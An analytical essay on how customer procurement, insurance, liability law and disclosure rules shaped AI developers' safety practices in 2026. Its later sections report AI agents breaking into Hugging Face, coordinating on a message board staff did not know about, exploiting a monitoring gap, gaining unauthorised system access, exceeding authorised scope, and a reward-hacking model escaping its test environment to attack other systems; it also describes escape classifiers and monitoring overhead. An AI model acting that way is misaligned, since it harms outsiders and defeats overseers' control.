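This is a model, and nobody has measured the effect. Choi points out that no dataset records how much authority firms give to systems of different capability. Some survey results are consistent with the model. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Das and Aryan, 2026) describes a survey of 500 large firms by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and just 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to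 sensitive data. The survey report concludes that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling". But Infosys sells AI deployment services, and firms might give the same answers if their agents simply made too many mistakes. A better test would follow firms as they upgrade to a more capable system and see whether those with the most to lose and the weakest controls give it less authority.

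### Logs under the customer's own keys

Large customers can ask for controls as a condition of buying. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it started keeping business customers' data for 30 days to catch people who spread an attack over many sessions and accounts that each look harmless alone. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this difficult to accept, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company revised the policy in September 2026.

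Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software scans it for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read them. This matters to a law firm or drug company that must control who sees privileged documents or safety reports.

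Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Wells Fargo said the result was "exactly what we asked for". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says these were self-selected large buyers, not a sample of the market. But The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before, so demand probably extended beyond Anthropic's customers.

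This is good evidence that customers can change a guardrail through procurement, but they changed who holds and reviews the data, not what the model may do. Anthropic does not charge them extra for the system, although cloud providers bill them for storage.

The monitoring also protects people whom someone might use Claude to attack, and the new arrangement protects them less well in two ways. Until the new arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, which by Anthropic's reasoning makes attacks spread over many sessions harder to detect. And if a company is behind the misuse, the warning goes to that same company. The realistic alternative may have been worse, though, if banks had refused all monitoring or taken their work to a developer that does none.

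### From Air Canada to the makers of chatbots

In 2024, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, which gave other companies a reason to check the information their chatbots gave customers. The ruling put no direct pressure on the software's developer. A developer bears such a loss only if the buyer recovers the money under its contract or the injured person sues the developer.

Families have since sued AI companies. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, faced similar lawsuits and stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters that November. Regulators and legislators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits were probably only part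 of the reason for these changes.

A lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, tests whether a seller can be liable to people who never bought its product. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, claims that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the suit proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. If claims like this succeed, developers will have a financial reason to protect at least some of the people affected by their customers' decisions.

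Courts can also demand more care than an industry usually takes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which an American court held that a tugboat should have carried a working radio, even though most tugboats did not. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. By the same logic, the paper argues, voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight, because they help a court decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

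### Insurers that exclude AI and insurers that test it

Until recently, most business insurance didn't mention AI, so a hospital could expect its ordinary policies to cover an AI system's mistake. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as libel. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* adds that the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any use of AI.

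According to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), thousands of general liability policies already contained the standard exclusion by September. Two months later, Lucas (2026) warned insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most of their clients had not checked. But the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is still in policies that do not mention AI.

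Where an insurance exclusion applies, the buyer bears the loss and may use AI less. Suppose an insurer in Choi's model pays half of every loss without charging more for heavier use of AI. The firm then faces a loss, *L*, of 2 instead of 4, and at a capability of 4 it chooses a deployment of about 4.3. If the insurer then excludes these losses, *L* returns to 4 and the firm reduces its deployment to 2.

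Cover written specifically for AI might help the buyer choose a safer system, which an exclusion doesn't do. Insurers often run simulations to estimate how frequently a system will make mistakes before they agree to cover it. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, calls this a "de facto audit". This testing is the clearest safeguard this market has produced so far. Brokers and insurers say they could also make particular guardrails a condition of cover.

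Suppose a hospital group uses AI for 100,000 tasks a year, and a harmful mistake leads to an average claim of $500,000. A system that causes such a claim once in 10,000 tasks would produce expected claims of $5 million a year, compared with $500,000 for one that does so once in 100,000. If an insurer could tell the systems apart, it could charge $4.5 million less to cover the safer one, and the hospital group could afford to pay that system's developer more. Otherwise the insurer would charge the same for both, and the group would have no saving to spend on the safer system.

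Insurance may also encourage hospitals to keep a person in charge. If an AI scribe invents a symptom and the doctor misses it, ordinary malpractice insurance would probably cover the claim, according to National Law Review. Cover is less certain if the note goes straight into a prescription order without a doctor reading it. A hospital therefore has a financial reason to require a doctor's signature, even if busy doctors sign without reading closely.

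For the largest risks, there isn't enough insurance to have much influence. Munich Re, one of the biggest reinsurers, covers AI errors up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, said the billions of dollars of cover that leading developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He gains if people think AI insurance is scarce, but Munich Re's limit supports his point.

A victim of a rogue agent may be better insured than the company running it. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Hugging Face attack, says a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or software. The professional liability cover held by the company running the agent will generally pay only if the company itself did something wrong. If the victim's insurer pays, it may try to recover the money from the developer.

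### Laws that hold developers to their own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that has promised to run a filter against biological weapons can face a penalty for failing to run it. It can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons. So the law makes voluntary guardrails binding but doesn't set how strict they must be.

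Developers must also summarise for the state any catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents. Several incident categories require death or injury, so a break-in that causes only financial loss may fall outside them.

Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 add outside scrutiny, which can find problems that a developer has missed. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when the findings came out in October.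 An audit law would be more useful if it required auditors to verify such fixes.

### Who made developers act in 2026

The security incidents of summer 2026 are a rough test of which of these pressures matter. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for the pause, the attack and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have critical cyber abilities, and does not mention customers.

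Most of OpenAI's new controls apply to work that customers never see. The company now isolates riskier training jobs from the internet and uses software to detect signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to escape. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, though the proportion varies widely. That is a substantial overhead, and there is no sign that customers asked for the monitoring.

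The need for closer monitoring was well known. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called closely watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's staff had told a security conference that the agents worked together for months before the attack, using a message board that employees did not know about.

Anthropic made its biggest shift of staff before its own incidents came to light. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic says it acted because its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced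 attackers, and because its own use of agents had outgrown its controls. The work benefited customers by reducing the number of accounts with access to their data, but Anthropic does not say that customers asked for it.

On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It then suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must follow new rules, such as checking that the test environment is sealed and stating in every prompt which targets are off limits.

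| Change in 2026 | Reason the company gave | Visible role of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers (from April) | Threat from attackers, and its own growing use of agents | None |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced in August) | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | None |
| Anthropic pauses outside cyber tests and some training (summer) | Its own incidents | None |
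| Anthropic lets customers hold monitoring data (September) | Customers' difficulty with its 30-day rule | They helped design the replacement |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | A research model's unauthorised internet access | None |

The companies gave these reasons themselves, and they would rather admit to caution than to fear of lawsuits or lost sales. Public officials were pressuring them. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and that OpenAI told lawmakers it was developing automatic shutdown controls. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months.

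Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for the industry to coordinate its pace. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, publicly accused them of gambling with people's lives. His accusation came too late to explain the August pauses, though employees may have been pushing for the pauses privately.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had dropped plans to release it in October. A bank could not safely give such an agent access to payments, so releasing it might have lost OpenAI customers. But an agent that exceeds its authority also endangers outsiders, as Hugging Face had discovered, and the newspaper's report does not show which concern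 mattered more.

The later evidence also suggests that customer demand did not drive these decisions. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after cutting off their internet access and having teams of agents try to break out. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic said it delayed training and releases in November to free staff for safety and security work.

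The public record suggests that developers changed how they train and test models mainly because of the incidents and their fear of worse ones. Regulators and lawmakers added pressure, and customers had little visible influence except over the handling of their own data. Internal emails released in a lawsuit could change that assessment, especially if they show managers worrying about particular customers.

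### What customers seldom ask for

The companies that Das and Aryan describe want to limit what an agent can do and which systems it can reach, and to decide when a person has to step in. Anthropic's customers wanted control of their logs and of who reviews them. An adviser quoted in IT Brew's *Should IT pros worry about rogue AI agents?* suggests requiring AI vendors to show what controls they have on running agents. He runs a company that sells data-governance tools, as do many others who give such advice. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, Alspach (2026) reports that security vendors and resellers similarly say businesses can no longer assume a developer's built-in safeguards will meet their needs.

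Public accounts of what customers want seldom mention limits on how developers train and test models internally, or protection for people outside the contract. That may be partly because customers weren't asked about either. Anthropic was consulting its customers about data storage, so they had little reason to bring up its training. A bank also gains little from limits on a developer's internal work and cannot easily check whether the developer is complying.

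Training matters even to customers who care only about their own losses, because some dangerous behaviour seems to start there. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating, or had already cheated on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems to get a better score. No publicly available model that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and other causes may matter too, but the results suggest that customers who negotiate only over permissions are addressing the problem late.

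Access limits help outsiders, since an agent without an internet connection can't attack a stranger's website. But in Choi's model, a firm can make each use of AI safer and still expose outsiders to more harm. At a capability of 4, the firm without access limits chooses a deployment of 2 and expects to lose 8 to break-ins. Holding access at the weakest system's level halves the expected loss per unit of deployment, from 4 to 2, but the firm then triples its deployment to 6, so its expected loss rises to 12.

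Suppose outsiders lose half as much as the firm does in any break-in. Their expected losses then increase from 4 to 6, while the firm's profit rises from 2 to 18. Society gains overall, but outsiders are worse off unless someone compensates them.

The view that customers buy the wrong kind of safety is therefore mostly right about what developers do internally, but too pessimistic about deployed agents. The permissions and monitoring that a bank wants for its own protection can also stop an agent from harming people outside the bank. How much those people benefit depends on whether the bank uses its safer agents to do the same amount of work or far more.

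### What liability and disclosure would change

If the firm in Choi's model had to pay for outsiders' losses as well as its own, *L* would rise from 4 to 6. Without access limits, the firm would cut its deployment from 2 to about 0.2. With access limits, it would cut deployment only from 6 to about 5.1 and raise security spending from 6 to 7.4. Outsiders' expected losses would fall from 6 to about 4.2, and the firm would compensate them for the remaining losses. Liability would therefore discourage careless uses of AI much more than careful ones.

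Choi's firm is a customer, but the same reasoning applies to a developer that runs agents on its own computers. Kierans and colleagues favour the rule used for nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. Under such a rule, a developer would have to consider the losses of anyone its models might attack, or help somebody else to attack. As with the tugboat's radio, a claimant could also compare in court the extra computing that monitoring requires, which OpenAI estimates at 20%, with the damage that monitoring would have prevented.

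America also limits how much nuclear operators have to pay after an accident. Kierans and colleagues suggest using similar caps to reward AI developers that earn a safety certificate. This could encourage better documentation, but a cap also removes the financial reason to prevent losses above it. Certification would have to be strict enough to make up for that lost incentive.

Anthropic confirms that OpenAI's disclosure of its incident prompted it to search its own test records. It began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and found break-ins dating back to April. Anthropic might have taken much longer to find them if OpenAI had kept quiet.

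Publishing risk reports can also reveal gaps that customers would never notice. Anthropic's August risk report showed that the company's filters against biological weapons had been off for conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. There were 133 million such conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Customers might have seen no sign of this, because the filters on the products they bought could have been working throughout.

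But writing problems down can create legal risks for executives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover executives against lawsuits over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That would give executives a strong reason to fix known problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found similar "strategic overlooking" in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. Disclosure rules would work better if they protected employees who report problems and penalised companies that fail to look for them.
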